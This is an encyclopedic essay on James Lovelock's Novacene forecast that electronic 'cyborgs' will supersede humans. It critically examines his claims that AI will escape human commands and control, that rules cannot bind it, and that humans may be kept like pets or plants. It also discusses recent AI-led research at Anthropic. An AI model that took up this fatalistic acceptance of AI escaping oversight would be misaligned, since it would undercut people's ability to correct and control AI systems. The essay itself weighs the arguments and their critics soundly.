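# James Lovelock's acceptance of humanity being superseded by AI

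## Lovelock, Gaia and the road to Novacene

James Lovelock was a British chemist and inventor, best known for the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things and their surroundings form one system that keeps the Earth fit for life. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Lovelock, James* gives his dates as 26 July 1919 to 26 July 2022, his 103rd birthday. In his last years he argued that artificial intelligence would soon replace humans as the leading intelligence on Earth, and that people had no reason to fear this. His fullest statement of the idea is *Novacene*, a short book published in July 2019, the month he turned 100. He had no background in AI research and came to the idea through the Gaia hypothesis, and much of what he expected of machines makes sense only in light of that hypothesis.

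### An independent scientist

Lovelock graduated in chemistry from Manchester in 1941 and went to work at the National Institute for Medical Research in London. Mossman (2019) recounts in a *New Statesman* profile that Lovelock was freezing and reviving hamsters there and wanted to measure the fatty acids in their blood. A colleague, Archer Martin, had invented the gas chromatograph, which separates a mixture into its components. It was not sensitive enough for hamster blood, so Lovelock worked on something better and eventually built the electron capture detector of 1957, which picks up minute traces of pesticides and other pollutants. In *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, the journalist Bryan Appleyard reports Lovelock's example of its sensitivity: if someone in Japan waved a towel soaked in a chemical, a detector in England could register it a week later.

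In the early 1970s he took the detector to sea and found chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, in the air over the whole ocean. He recalls in *A Rough Ride to the Future* (Lovelock, 2015) that he paid for most of this himself. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland soon afterwards worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Lovelock had just stated in print that the gases posed no conceivable hazard, which he later called a blunder. His measurements were generally better than his forecasts. In 2006 he predicted in a book that climate change would leave only a handful of humans alive. Eight years later he told *Nature* that the book had been "over the top", in an interview that Scientific American reprinted as *"Gaia Hypothesis" Originator James Lovelock Reflects on His Career*. He added that independent scientists can admit mistakes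 much more easily than government departments can.

He had been independent since 1961, when he left the institute. Hewlett-Packard paid him a retainer for 32 years, and he also worked for NASA, Shell and the British security services. This left him free to cross disciplines and pursue strange ideas without an employer or department to stop him.

NASA wanted help finding life on Mars. The general plan was to land a probe and test the soil, but Lovelock looked at the atmosphere instead. On a dead planet, the gases in the atmosphere react with one another until they are close to chemical equilibrium. Living things keep adding gases that would otherwise disappear, so a planet with life has an atmosphere far from equilibrium. Earth's atmosphere is far from equilibrium and Mars's is not, so Lovelock told NASA that Mars was lifeless.

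### Gaia and Daisyworld

The Mars work led Lovelock to the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that if life alters the air this much, it might also alter it in ways that keep the planet habitable. The novelist William Golding, a neighbour, suggested the name, after the Greek goddess of the Earth, and Lovelock developed the hypothesis through the 1970s with the microbiologist Lynn Margulis. His favourite evidence was that the Earth had stayed cool as the Sun grew brighter. In a passage of *Novacene* quoted in the London Review of Books, he writes that the Sun has brightened by about 20 per cent over 3.5 billion years, which should have been enough to heat the Earth's surface to 50°C and sterilise it.

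Biologists wanted to know how organisms with no foresight could regulate a planet. In 1983 Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson answered with Daisyworld, a computer model of an imaginary planet whose star slowly brightens and whose only inhabitants are black daisies and white daisies. The temperature of such a planet depends on a simple balance, in which the heat it radiates must equal the sunlight it absorbs:

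S(1 − A) = σT⁴

Here S is the average sunlight reaching each square metre, A is the share reflected back to space, T is the temperature and σ is a fixed constant. S rises as the star brightens, and the daisies can change A.

At first the planet is barely warm enough for anything to grow. Black daisies absorb more light than white ones, so they are warmer and grow faster in the cold. As they spread, the planet darkens, A falls and the surface warms. As the star brightens, the black daisies become too hot, while the white ones reflect more light, stay cooler and spread. A rises, so the planet absorbs a smaller share of the sunlight. If S goes up by 10 per cent, the temperature stays the same so long as the absorbed share falls by about 9 per cent. If the planet gets too cold, the black daisies recover. The temperature therefore stays nearly steady over a long period of brightening that would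 have kept heating a bare planet, even though each daisy only grows where it grows best. Once white daisies cover all the ground, the planet can't reflect a larger share of the light, and any further brightening heats it.

The evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould dismissed Gaia as "a metaphor, not a mechanism", meaning that Lovelock had not shown how the regulation came about. Daisyworld does contain a mechanism, but for an invented planet where the colour that suits the daisy also happens to suit the climate. William Hamilton, another evolutionary biologist, raised this problem in a 1995 letter that Lovelock printed as an appendix to *A Rough Ride to the Future*. Hamilton conceded that natural selection would act on a daisy's colour, because the colour affects the daisy's own growth, but he asked why anyone should expect what is good for the individual to stabilise the environment. A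 microbe on the sea floor benefits from getting rid of its waste, but that waste may disrupt the environment of the whole planet. This seems a harder objection than Gould's, because adding more daisies to the model would not answer it.

Watson himself later backed away from the idea that any living planet will regulate its climate. He pointed out that complex life could only have evolved on a planet whose climate stayed tolerable for a very long time, so we would find ourselves on such a planet even if its climate had stayed stable by luck.

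Part of Gaia has nonetheless become ordinary science. Earth system science, now an established field, studies the feedbacks between life, air, oceans, ice and rock. The *London Review* critic gives the example of whales, which feed at depth and defecate near the surface. This fertilises algae, which take carbon from the air, and some of that carbon sinks when the algae die. Researchers widely accept that life shapes the planet's climate and chemistry to this degree. They still disagree about whether life tends to do so in its own favour, and Lovelock's later forecast about machines depends on that stronger claim.

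### His words for the ages and their inhabitants

The ecologist Eugene Stoermer coined "Anthropocene" in the 1980s for the period in which people have visibly altered the living environment. Lovelock used it for the age of human power over the planet and dated its start to 1712, when an engine built by the Devon blacksmith Thomas Newcomen began pumping water out of a coal mine. Wind, water and horses had done work for centuries, but Lovelock considered Newcomen's engine, at about 4 kilowatts, the first strong source of power that others could copy cheaply and run day and night. He set the threshold at roughly one kilowatt per square metre, close to the flow of sunlight the Earth received when life began. From then on, he thought, inventions evolved about a million times faster than organisms do by natural selection.

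The Novacene is his name for the age after that, in which electronic beings are the leading intelligence. Its beginning is less clear. Lovelock told Appleyard in a 2019 interview that "Marconi started it", by sending radio signals across the Atlantic in 1901. In Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, he said that it "already has begun", and pointed to recent game-playing programs. In a chapter of *新星世* (2021), the Chinese edition of *Novacene*, Lovelock (洛夫洛克) places the decisive step at the point where manufacturers needed computers to design and make computers. The finest wire a person can see and handle is about a micrometre thick. The wires in a recent Intel chip are some seventy times thinner, and no craftsman could make one by hand. He says the age will fully arrive only when a form of life can reproduce and correct its own copying errors deliberately.

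Lovelock's use of "cyborg" can mislead, because most people use the word for a mixture of flesh and machine. He knew this, but used it to mean an organism as self-sufficient as a human and made of engineered materials, which he took to be the sense intended by Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, who coined the word in 1960. The cyborgs of *Novacene* are wholly electronic and descend from today's AI systems. He was less precise in conversation. He told Science Focus that they would be "biological entities", and talked of a more efficient communication system for human brains, which sounds more like the hybrid he had favoured a few years earlier.

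Humans are superseded once cyborgs replace them as the most capable intelligence on Earth, whether or not humans survive. Lovelock treated human extinction as a separate, later step.

### From merging to replacement

Lovelock was already imagining electronic successors in *A Rough Ride to the Future*, published in 2014. He favored a route based on endosymbiosis, which Margulis described as one cell taking in another and the two becoming a single organism, as happened in the ancestry of plants. He thought people and electronics might join in the same way. He dated the first step to 1958, when a Swedish surgeon implanted a cardiac pacemaker. Lovelock's own pacemaker had a transmitter and receiver, so a technician could adjust it without surgery.

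Lovelock doubted that raw computing power would be enough for machines to overtake us. His desktop computer in 1981 had one megabyte of memory. The one he used to write the 2014 book had 10,000 times the capacity and ran 1,000 times faster, yet word processing had hardly improved. He suggested that performance rises only as the fourth root of the number of components, so that 10,000 times as many parts would make a computer ten times better, but he admitted that this was only a guess.

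Intuition mattered more to him, and he believed it to be the source of invention and of most good science. In 2014 he asked whether any existing or forthcoming computer was capable of it and left the question open, allowing that a rebel machine might have it. He was firmer in a 2015 interview with Newsweek, saying that computers might in principle become a self-sufficient form of life and destroy us, but that this was unlikely because they are purely rational creations and "you can't do rational intuition". He expected a hybrid of human and machine, again citing his pacemaker, and worried that someone might hack it. He also said that silicon-based life could bear more heat than ours.

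Human survival still mattered greatly to Lovelock at this stage. In 2014 he had argued that electronic life could not start without people, and that if humanity failed there was probably no time for another species to evolve the necessary brains. *Leading environmentalist James Lovelock* (Johnston, 2016) reports a similar view from his introduction to the essay collection *The Earth and I*, where he writes that trying to save the planet is hubris and that it may matter more to save ourselves and, above all, "our ability to think". He called our survival crucial and did not conclude in 2016 that the thinker could be something other than human, though his emphasis on thinking may lead a reader to consider that possibility.

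Two years later he talked as if he had let go of it. In August 2018 he told the BBC's *Today* programme that humans might have "had our time". He called present AI trivial and simple, but expected that forms of life based on it would before long "take over and run the planet for heaven knows how long". Griffin's (2018) account, *Environmental expert James Lovelock says humans may have had their day*, contains nothing about merging.

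*Novacene* cites two programs from Google's AI company DeepMind as evidence. The first, AlphaGo, beat a professional Go player in October 2015. Computers had been beating chess champions since 1997, but a Go player has about 250 possible moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so the number of possible continuations soon becomes unmanageable. AlphaGo combined search with learning, partly from human input. Its successor AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned only by playing against itself, and within 24 hours it was better than any human at chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese form of chess.

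AlphaZero impressed Lovelock because it had taught itself and because it searched so little. At chess it examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, the best conventional program, examined 70 million. In the extract from the book reprinted in Peter Fisk's *James Lovelock at 100* (2019), he credits AlphaZero with an AI "form of intuition" and takes its success as a sign that the Novacene has begun. The comparison with Stockfish is fair, because a program that wins while examining nearly 900 times fewer positions must be choosing well which ones to examine. His comparison with people is weaker. He sets AlphaZero's 24 hours beside the 10,000 hours that people supposedly need to master a skill, and concludes that it is at least 400 times faster than we are. But those hours measure elapsed time, and a program can play a great many games at once. AlphaZero's autonomy was also narrow, because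 although it learned without human examples, people had given it the rules and specified what counted as winning.

It is a reasonable guess that AlphaZero changed Lovelock's mind. He spoke to *Newsweek* before his 96th birthday in July 2015, some months before AlphaGo's match, and the quality he then denied to computers is the one he later found in AlphaZero. But in the extract he presents the programs as evidence for the new age without mentioning his earlier doubt, and he describes no conversion to Science Focus or to Appleyard either. His view also changed less sharply than the *Newsweek* interview suggests, because he had left the question of machine intuition open the year before.

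### Whose words are they?

Lovelock wrote *Novacene* with help from Bryan Appleyard. Lovelock's 55,000-word text, Appleyard recalls, baffled the publisher. The publisher was anxious and short of time, and Appleyard spent three months on the manuscript. By his own account he "shortened, clarified and organized the text, added some poetry". He was a sympathetic editor who had known Lovelock since 1988 and had warmly praised him in *Gaia Help Us*, a review of an earlier book. The copyright page reproduced in the Czech edition, *Novacén* (2022), names both men, and The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* lists the book as by Lovelock "with Bryan Appleyard".

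Appleyard may have meant "added some poetry" literally, since the book opens with a line of Wallace Stevens and one chapter takes its title from Richard Brautigan's poem about machines of loving grace. Or he may have meant that he made the prose more poetic, in which case some of the most quotable sentences could be his.

The interviews are limited evidence of whether Lovelock or Appleyard wrote the wording of *Novacene*. Lovelock's remark to Appleyard that he pictures cyborgs "entirely speculatively, as spheres" matches a sentence in the book word for word. Several of his answers in Science Focus, including the one on AlphaZero, also match its text, so somebody probably pasted them in. The ideas can be attributed to Lovelock with more confidence, because electronic successors, the date of 1712 and the picture of humans as the species that first harvested information all appear in *A Rough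 Ride to the Future*, which carries his name alone. It is safer to credit a striking phrase that occurs only in *Novacene* to the book than to either man.

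## Loss of control described as evolution

Lovelock accepted that humans would lose control of the machines, but he told Appleyard in 2019, "This isn't a takeover of the world, it's an evolution". He said that natural selection was driving it and that "you can't avoid it". A year earlier he had told the BBC, as Griffin reported, that life based on AI would "take over and run the planet". Electronic life ends up in charge in both remarks, but in the later one he compares its rise to earlier changes in the history of life.

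### A new kingdom with human parents

Lovelock called cyborgs "another kingdom of life", alongside animals and plants. In *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, Powell (2019) asked him why he expected humans and AI to follow separate paths, when futurists such as Ray Kurzweil expected them to converge. Lovelock said the idea came from working with Lynn Margulis. Simpler forms of life had combined to produce both animals and plants, which then evolved very differently. Animals move about and think, while plants sit in the ground and collect sunlight. In his view, we would be to cyborgs what plants are to us.

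Margulis's work supports this less well than he suggested. In 2014 he had used endosymbiosis to argue for the opposite outcome, a merger of people and electronics. His new argument depends on the later divergence of animals and plants. But animals and plants inherited their cells and genetic code from a common ancestor, whereas wholly electronic beings would inherit neither from us. "Kingdom" therefore conveys how different cyborgs would be from us, but doesn't literally describe their descent. The word also covers much more than one species. *Gaia, Cyborgs, and the Novacene* (Höller, 2021) quotes a passage of *Novacene* that describes "a parallel ecosystem ranging from microorganism to animal-sized entities".

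Lovelock's cyborgs are linked to us because we make them. "We shall be parents of the cyborgs", he writes in the book extract Nautilus published as *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), where Gaia is the midwife. In another sentence of the book, quoted in the London Review of Books, humans are both "parents and midwives". Lovelock thinks electronic life could not start by itself. He told Science Focus that the Earth has no natural source of the parts it needs, such as ultrafine wires of pure unbroken metal. He also argues that if electronic life could assemble itself on a planet, it would evolve so quickly that it would have filled the universe by now, yet space appears empty. The argument about wires is stronger, because the universe would also look empty if electronic life started unaided but very rarely, or never spread.

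Lovelock described humans as the parents of cyborgs mainly in the sense of producing them, rather than raising them. *Novacene* calls cyborgs "our offspring" and counts thermostats and mobile phones among "our new children". In Appleyard's paraphrase, we will be their parents but they will not be our children, because they will rapidly become utterly different from us. Neither description covers how the parents might influence what their offspring come to value.

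Lovelock also compared AI with mammals. When mammals first appeared, he told Appleyard, things changed, but "the things that existed beforehand continued to exist". Mammals did live alongside the dinosaurs for well over 100 million years, mostly as small animals, and came to dominate the land only after an asteroid impact had wiped out every dinosaur except the birds. Humans, who are also mammals, have since driven many other species to extinction. The comparison shows that newcomers need not destroy what was there before, but it gives little reason to expect the same of newcomers that quickly become dominant. Lovelock also did not expect the coexistence to last forever, since he thought organic Gaia would probably die in the end.

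Lovelock told Mossman that the change was "just part of evolution" and that people don't want to admit "we are not the ultimate end-point". This is sound biology, because evolution has no final product. Reviewers in the *London Review* and *Resurgence* described humans as one link in a chain, which fits his view but is not his wording. When *Prospect* asked him whether humanity was doomed, he replied that all species are, because they are "obliged to evolve and change". He added that we like to think the change will be for the better, "but who can be sure of this?", a doubt that also applies to his own forecast.

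### Ten thousand times faster

The comparison with plants is based on speed. Signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second in the fastest human nerve fibres and about 200 million metres a second in copper wire, which is about two million times faster. In the extract from *Novacene* that Peter Fisk reprinted, Lovelock says electronic life could in theory think a million times faster than we do, but he considers 10,000 times more realistic. He also estimates that we think and act about 10,000 times faster than plants, so cyborgs would find us about as slow as we find plants.

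An event would seem to last 10,000 times longer to a cyborg than to us. One second would seem like nearly three hours, and ten minutes of our talk like about 69 days. If a committee took a week to decide whether to switch a system off, the system would have the equivalent of about 190 years to think about it. Speed therefore matters for control, even if the machine is no wiser than the committee.

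Lovelock gave different figures for how much faster cyborgs would think than humans. *Novacene* estimates that a new cyborg would need about an hour to become aware of its surroundings. At 10,000 times human speed, that is about 14 months of experience, which seems reasonable compared with a human infant. But the book also says that a flight to Australia would feel 10,000 times longer to a cyborg and last about 3,000 years. A 24-hour flight would seem to last about 27 years at that speed, and only a million-fold difference would bring it close to 3,000. In a 2021 email to Höller, Lovelock used a million for the difference in thinking speed, without the reduction he had applied in the book.

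In his later profile of Lovelock, Appleyard writes that AI could digest all human thought since the first settlements, 12,000 years ago, "in minutes". The arithmetic doesn't support this as written. One mind working in sequence at 10,000 times our speed would need 1.2 years to get through 12,000 years of thinking, and at a million times our speed it would need more than four days. To finish in ten minutes, it would have to run at about 630 million times our speed, or about 63,000 minds at 10,000 times our speed would have to divide the work. These figures cover only a single continuous train of thought, and billions of people have lived in that time. Reading everything people wrote down would be a much smaller task.

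Speed is also different from understanding, since a dog's brain running 10,000 times faster would still be a dog's brain. Lovelock used another comparison for the gap in understanding, telling Powell that for us to make sense of a world run by cyborgs would be like "a dog trying to understand a genius". He writes that cyborgs would be able to move no faster than we do, though he treats this mainly as a source of boredom on long journeys. This limit also matters for control, because a cyborg that could plan a factory in seconds would still have to wait for the concrete to set. People would therefore have more time to notice and respond to what it built than to what it thought.

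### What he conceded about control

Lovelock writes in the Nautilus extract that once cyborgs are established, we will no more be their masters "than our much-loved pet is in charge of us". He suggests that seeing ourselves this way may be our best option if we want to persist in their world. He finds negotiation between humans and cyborgs "almost impossible to imagine". When Powell asked whether we could communicate with cyborgs, Lovelock said he had tried and failed to imagine a world run by them, though doing so would have helped the book.

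Lovelock did not expect rules or commands to help. In the passages Fisk reprinted, he expected cyborgs to keep us as collaborators out of self-interest and "not because of our imposed rules", and said we can "neither guess nor mandate" what the long-term future will be like. Höller quotes another passage, in which Lovelock described cyborgs as "entirely free of human commands" because they will have evolved from code they wrote themselves.

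Lovelock asks how we should plan our "diplomacy" in the last years of the Anthropocene, so that humans and the rest of organic life can enjoy "a peaceful retirement" during the first stage of the transition. He calls this a huge problem that technical or scientific expertise cannot solve, and offers no answer. He had no proposal for keeping control of cyborgs, or for securing terms from them before we lost it. Many people who fear AI could agree with him up to this point, but would disagree about what cyborgs would do next. Lovelock relied on the cyborgs' need for a cool planet, and writes that without Gaia's overwhelming presence they would "in no time be our masters".

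### Is it still natural selection?

Natural selection occurs, without anyone intending it, when organisms vary, their offspring inherit the differences, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Lovelock's cyborgs would improve and copy themselves, correcting errors as soon as they found them. He writes that "much faster intentional selection" will replace Darwin's natural selection. This is hard to reconcile with what he told Appleyard in the month the book came out, that natural selection was the driving force and could not be avoided.

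Lovelock came closest to reconciling deliberate change with evolution when he told *Science Focus* that some things would change deliberately, "but it's still evolution". He said the organism that leaves the most progeny succeeds, and he thought the same would be true of cyborgs. In a *New Scientist* interview quoted by Mind Matters (2019), he saw "Mr Darwin hovering in the background" of AlphaGo, then said that AIs "will create themselves".

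One reasonable version of this idea is that designers supply the variation and competition selects among their designs, so that successful ones are copied more and become the basis for the next. Animal breeding, which Darwin used to introduce his theory, already combines inheritance with deliberate choice. But this version requires many competing designs. If a single system rewrote itself towards a fixed aim and removed every copying error, there would be almost no variation to select from, and "engineering" would be a more natural name for the process.

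Lovelock did not say which of these he had in mind. Krzanowski (2021), reviewing *Novacene* for a philosophy of science journal, complains that exactly how the cyborgs would evolve "is not explained". Höller asks who or what would determine the intention behind intentional selection.

How calm we should be depends partly on whether natural selection or intention drives the process, but calling it evolution is not reassuring in either case. If natural selection drives it, the cyborgs that leave the most copies will spread, whether or not they treat people well. Hamilton's objection to Daisyworld applies here too, because what benefits an individual cyborg may not benefit the planet or its other inhabitants. If intention drives it, a great deal depends on what the first cyborgs want, and therefore on the people who build them.

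### Does evolution make it inevitable?

Lovelock told Appleyard that natural selection was unavoidable, which is not quite the same as saying that cyborgs are unavoidable. The phrase "inevitable next step" comes from the review in *Resurgence*. But Lovelock did write as though the arrival of cyborgs were settled, describing humans as "already in the process of giving birth".

Evolution does not guarantee that AI will supersede humanity. *Novacene* calls human existence "a freakish one-off", so on Lovelock's own account evolution could easily have failed to produce any intelligence like ours. People also change the course of evolution. They bred wheat from wild grasses and eradicated smallpox, which, like humans, was a product of natural selection.

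The science writer Tom Chivers, who had published a book about the risks of AI, pressed this point in his review for UnHerd. He argued that the outcome is entirely up to us, because AIs will do what their makers build and instruct them to do. He thought a machine that followed its instructions too literally could be just as disastrous as one that rebelled. He concluded that if we assume, as Lovelock did, that the outcome is inevitable, "we abdicate our responsibility" for making it a good one. Meehan Crist made a related complaint, mainly about climate change, in the London Review of Books. She objected that treating history as a natural process makes events seem inevitable and "leaves no room for justice", because it lets us ignore politics and power.

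Lovelock would have rejected Chivers's assumption that AIs will keep doing what we tell them, but the objection does not depend on that assumption. If cyborgs will one day be free of human commands, the choices people make beforehand matter more, because there may be no chance to correct those choices later.

Some passages of *Novacene* do allow for choice. Lovelock writes that we must use our gift for information wisely, and that at this critical moment "the fate of the knowing cosmos hangs upon our response". The unanswered question about diplomacy also implies that planning could make a difference. These passages begin to answer Chivers, but Lovelock never says what a good response would be, or what builders of AI should do differently.

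Lovelock was also more certain than the evidence allowed. In *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, Powell (2019) asked the astrobiologist David Grinspoon about the forecast, and Grinspoon replied that such predictions rest on untested answers to big questions about the brain and consciousness.

One part of Lovelock's forecast has held up better than the rest. He dated the new age from the need to use computers "to design and make themselves". When he wrote this, computers were helping to design chips, but people still decided what the chips were for. AI has since taken on some of the research as well. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate appears in *Measurements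 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, keeps "leads" in quotation marks. Even so, Claude's role is much closer to what Lovelock described than chip design was in 2019.

It does not show that the process is beyond human control. People still supervise the work, and Anthropic expects the figures would shift if developers coordinated on the pace of AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company also wants the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. Anthropic warns that small faults in systems that build their successors could compound until "we lose control of them". Competition makes it hard for any one company to stop alone, since its rivals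 could carry on. Lovelock's talk of selection probably fits this competition best, but companies and governments can agree to change its terms, which mammals and plants never could.

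## Plants, pets and why the machines would keep us

Lovelock's calm therefore depended on what cyborgs would do with us. He thought they would keep us, partly because they might enjoy having us around, but mainly because they would need organic life to keep the Earth cool.

### Kew Gardens, the dog and the houseplant

In the book extract that Nautilus published, Lovelock writes that cyborg scientists "may well exhibit collections of live humans", much as Londoners go to the botanic garden at Kew to watch the plants. He told Science Focus that when somebody asked how a cyborg could take an interest in a creature thousands of times slower than itself, he thought, "Why do you go to Kew Gardens, then?" He also assured Powell that cyborgs would not find us dull, since people visit a great arboretum and take their children along.

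Lovelock also said that we have "all kinds of relationships with plants" and that he expected cyborgs to have a similar range of relationships with us. He loved his garden and meant this to be reassuring. But our relationships with plants include weeding, mowing and clearing forests for farmland, and the plants at Kew are treated better than most. A botanic garden also needs only a few specimens of each species, so cyborgs could take great pleasure in humans and still keep very few.

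Lovelock also uses the "much-loved pet" in *Novacene*, to explain who would be in charge. A pet suggests more affection than a visit to Kew, but he gives no reason why cyborgs should become fond of us. In the passages Peter Fisk reprinted, he expects us to go on "living in human societies", where the cyborgs would entertain us, or we would entertain them "just as flowers and pets delight us". He admits that this is uncomfortably close to *The Matrix*, the film in which machines keep people as a source of energy.

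Lovelock was less reassuring when he told Appleyard that we would be "maintained, tolerated because of the useful things we do". That is a weaker position than a pet's, because it lasts only as long as we are useful. In his NBC article, Powell paraphrases Lovelock as raising a bleaker possibility, that cyborgs might dismiss us as part of the planet's background. People would then survive without anyone having decided to keep them.

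Several of the phrases that readers now associate with Lovelock came from other writers. The Economist wrote "pets and play-things". Powell wrote of our "being treated like houseplants", and Meehan Crist also used the houseplant comparison in the London Review of Books. That comparison makes us sound more helpless than Lovelock did, since a houseplant depends on its owner to survive. His publisher erred in the other direction. In publicity for the book, reproduced by Mind Matters, it promised that "We will be partners in this project", but Lovelock himself wrote that "equals we cannot be".

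### The cooling argument

Lovelock put more weight on need than on pleasure. Humans and cyborgs would not go to war, he writes in the Nautilus extract, "because we need each other", and "Gaia will keep the peace". His reasoning, pieced together from the book and the interviews, runs as follows:

1. The Sun is getting brighter and will eventually overheat the Earth.
2. Neither humans nor cyborgs could live on an Earth much hotter than 50°C.
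3. Organic life cools the Earth.
4. Nowhere else in the solar system would suit cyborgs better.
5. Cyborgs will therefore preserve organic life, humans included.

This argument is appealing because it requires only that cyborgs want to go on existing and understand what that takes, not that they be kind or obedient. But every step after the first is open to doubt, and many of the doubts come from Lovelock's own statements.

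### How hot, and how soon?

The Sun brightens by roughly 1 per cent every 100 million years. As hydrogen in its core fuses into helium, the core contracts and grows hotter, which speeds up the fusion. In the energy balance behind Daisyworld, temperature varies with the fourth root of the sunlight absorbed. An extra 1 per cent of sunlight therefore warms the surface by about 0.7°C, which is less than people have warmed the planet since 1900. Feedbacks such as increased water vapour would add to the 0.7°C.

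The Sun is a very slow threat. Lovelock gave organic life several hundred million years, which would seem even longer to a cyborg. If cyborgs think 10,000 times faster than we do, 300 million years would seem to them like 3 trillion, more than 200 times the age of the universe. Lovelock acknowledged to Powell that cyborgs "may not worry about" so distant a future, so it is hard to see how that future could oblige them to look after us now. A fast mind could still plan that far ahead, but whether cyborgs looked after us would then depend on what they cared about.

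Lovelock had a better reason for cooling the planet soon. *Gaia's Fever*, another excerpt from the book, compares the Earth to Lovelock himself at 99, able to enjoy a pleasant decline but less able to survive an accident. An asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could kill much of the life that removes carbon dioxide from the air. If the Earth were already warm, the survivors might not be able to restore the cooling before the heat ran out of control. A cool planet has more margin for error, which would matter to cyborgs as well as to us. This answers much of the objection to his argument, although the wait between asteroids would also seem longer to cyborgs because they think faster.

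The limit of 50°C has a different basis for each kind of life. Lovelock had tested the limit for our kind on himself. In the 1940s he and a colleague, Owen Lidwell, had to find out what temperature destroys skin. They were supposed to burn anaesthetised rabbits, but found this repellent and burned themselves instead. A copper rod caused a burn in one minute at 50°C and in one second at 60°C. Below 50°C they saw no burn after five minutes.

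Electronics can take far more heat, and Lovelock suggests that electronic life might in theory withstand 200°C. But he thinks the oceans would prevent it from living at such a temperature on Earth. Water vapour is a greenhouse gas, so if the sea surface reached about 40°C, the vapour from evaporation would trap more heat and cause more evaporation. Lovelock puts the limit for any life on an ocean planet at an average of 47°C, compared with about 15°C today. Beyond that, the Earth would head towards a state like that of Venus, perhaps passing through a stage in which the water was neither liquid nor gas and dissolved rock. Cyborgs would therefore share our temperature limit, but only while the Earth had oceans.

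By 2019 Lovelock thought our safety depended on electronic life needing the same conditions as us, but a few years earlier he had valued it because it could live where we could not. In 2015, according to Newsweek, he said that carbon-based life could not last beyond 100 million years because the Earth would be too hot, but that a more heat-resistant form, such as electronic silicon, might extend life by another 500 million or even a billion years. Ramapo College's *A Rough Ride to the Future, by James Lovelock* recounts a similar hope in his 2014 book, that non-carbon life would long outlast wet, carbon-based life.

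These two positions are hard to reconcile. Electronic life can't outlive organic life by 500 million years if it needs organic life to keep it cool. It can survive that long if it learns to stay cool without organic life, but then it no longer has this reason to keep us.

### Plankton, mirrors and people

Organic life cools the Earth, chiefly by removing carbon dioxide. Lovelock's example is the chalk at Beachy Head in Sussex, which is made of the shells of tiny sea organisms and holds carbon that would otherwise be in the air. He also asked Appleyard to compare a slate roof on a hot day with a nearby conifer, which stays cooler by evaporating water. The conifer is a weaker example, because evaporation mostly moves heat from the tree into the air, whereas removing carbon dioxide lets the planet lose heat to space more easily.

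This kind of cooling can't continue forever, because plants need carbon dioxide to grow. Rain also removes the gas from the air by carrying it to silicate rocks, which react with it. Scientists expect the level to fall as the Sun brightens, until land plants starve. Centauri Dreams' *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024) describes models in which the plants last longer than expected. If the reactions with rock depend only weakly on temperature, a decline in plant growth can slow the loss of carbon dioxide or even reverse it for a time. But the carbon dioxide that keeps the plants alive also traps heat, so organic cooling would become less dependable just as solar heating became serious.

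Cyborgs would have other ways to cool the Earth. Lovelock told Science Focus that they might put up mirrors to reflect sunlight, and that such projects would be "well within their capability". To cancel a 1 per cent brightening of the Sun, mirrors in space would have to block 1 per cent of the sunlight heading for the Earth. That would take at least 1.3 million square kilometres of mirror, about the area of Peru, but the cyborgs would have 100 million years to build it. Appleyard writes that silicon-chip life alone could not maintain Gaia. But Lovelock's remarks about mirrors suggest that such life could at least control the temperature, and in the book he calls organic life only "the available mechanism".

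Tom Chivers asked in UnHerd why such powerful beings should keep the Earth in any recognisable form. He suggested they might strip away the atmosphere or turn the planet into memory banks and processors. Stripping away the atmosphere would keep the planet as a whole from overheating. Without greenhouse gases, an Earth that reflected as much light as it does now would average about −18°C. The surface would still bake at midday, as the Moon's does, but cyborgs could shelter underground. Everything that breathes would die. Chivers's objection seems to me the most damaging of all, because cyborgs could need a cool planet without needing life on it.

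Even if cyborgs did choose to rely on organic life, they might not need humans. Plants and plankton do most of the cooling, with some help from whales, and humans are currently heating the planet. Crist thought it "not at all clear" that Gaia needs humans to control the climate, and wondered whether cyborgs would keep us out of nostalgia or a sense of humour. Gaia worked without humans for more than 3 billion years, and even Appleyard writes that "she doesn't need us". When Powell pointed out that humans were doing a poor job of keeping things stable, Lovelock agreed and said overpopulation was part of the problem. Cyborgs who cared only about the climate might also conclude that there are too many of us.

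Lovelock answered in Science Focus that our function is "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level". This makes sense today, since plankton can't spot an approaching asteroid, or find CFCs in the air as Lovelock did. But he expected cyborgs to become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than us, so intelligence is what they would be least likely to need from us.

As an economist might point out, a less able worker can still be worth employing because the more able one has better things to do, but the job may not earn the less able worker enough to eat. Horses were as strong as ever when tractors arrived, yet farmers stopped keeping most of them. Many of the horses that remain in rich countries are kept for sport or company, which makes their position similar to that of the plants at Kew.

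Caution would be a better reason for cyborgs to keep us. Lovelock said the planet would need the continuous cooperation of the kingdoms of life, and that plants could not be "suddenly removed". Cyborgs who did not yet fully understand Gaia might hesitate to remove any large part of it, including us. How long this protected us would depend on how quickly they learned, and Lovelock expected them to learn very quickly.

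Hamilton's objection to Daisyworld also applies here, since competing cyborgs might fail to act on an interest they all shared. Humans need a cool planet too, yet we burn coal because each country enjoys the benefits of its own fuel and shares the damage with everyone else. Lovelock imagined the cyborgs communicating by telepathy, which might help them agree, but human governments already understand one another's positions on coal, and countries still burn it.

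### Why stay on Earth?

Lovelock told Science Focus that nowhere in the solar system would be better for cyborgs than Earth, and that Mars "certainly wouldn't be". In the book he is much less sure. He imagines the cyborgs asking why they should stay on a planet where oxygen is a nuisance and there is "far too much water for comfort", and suggests they might move to Mars.

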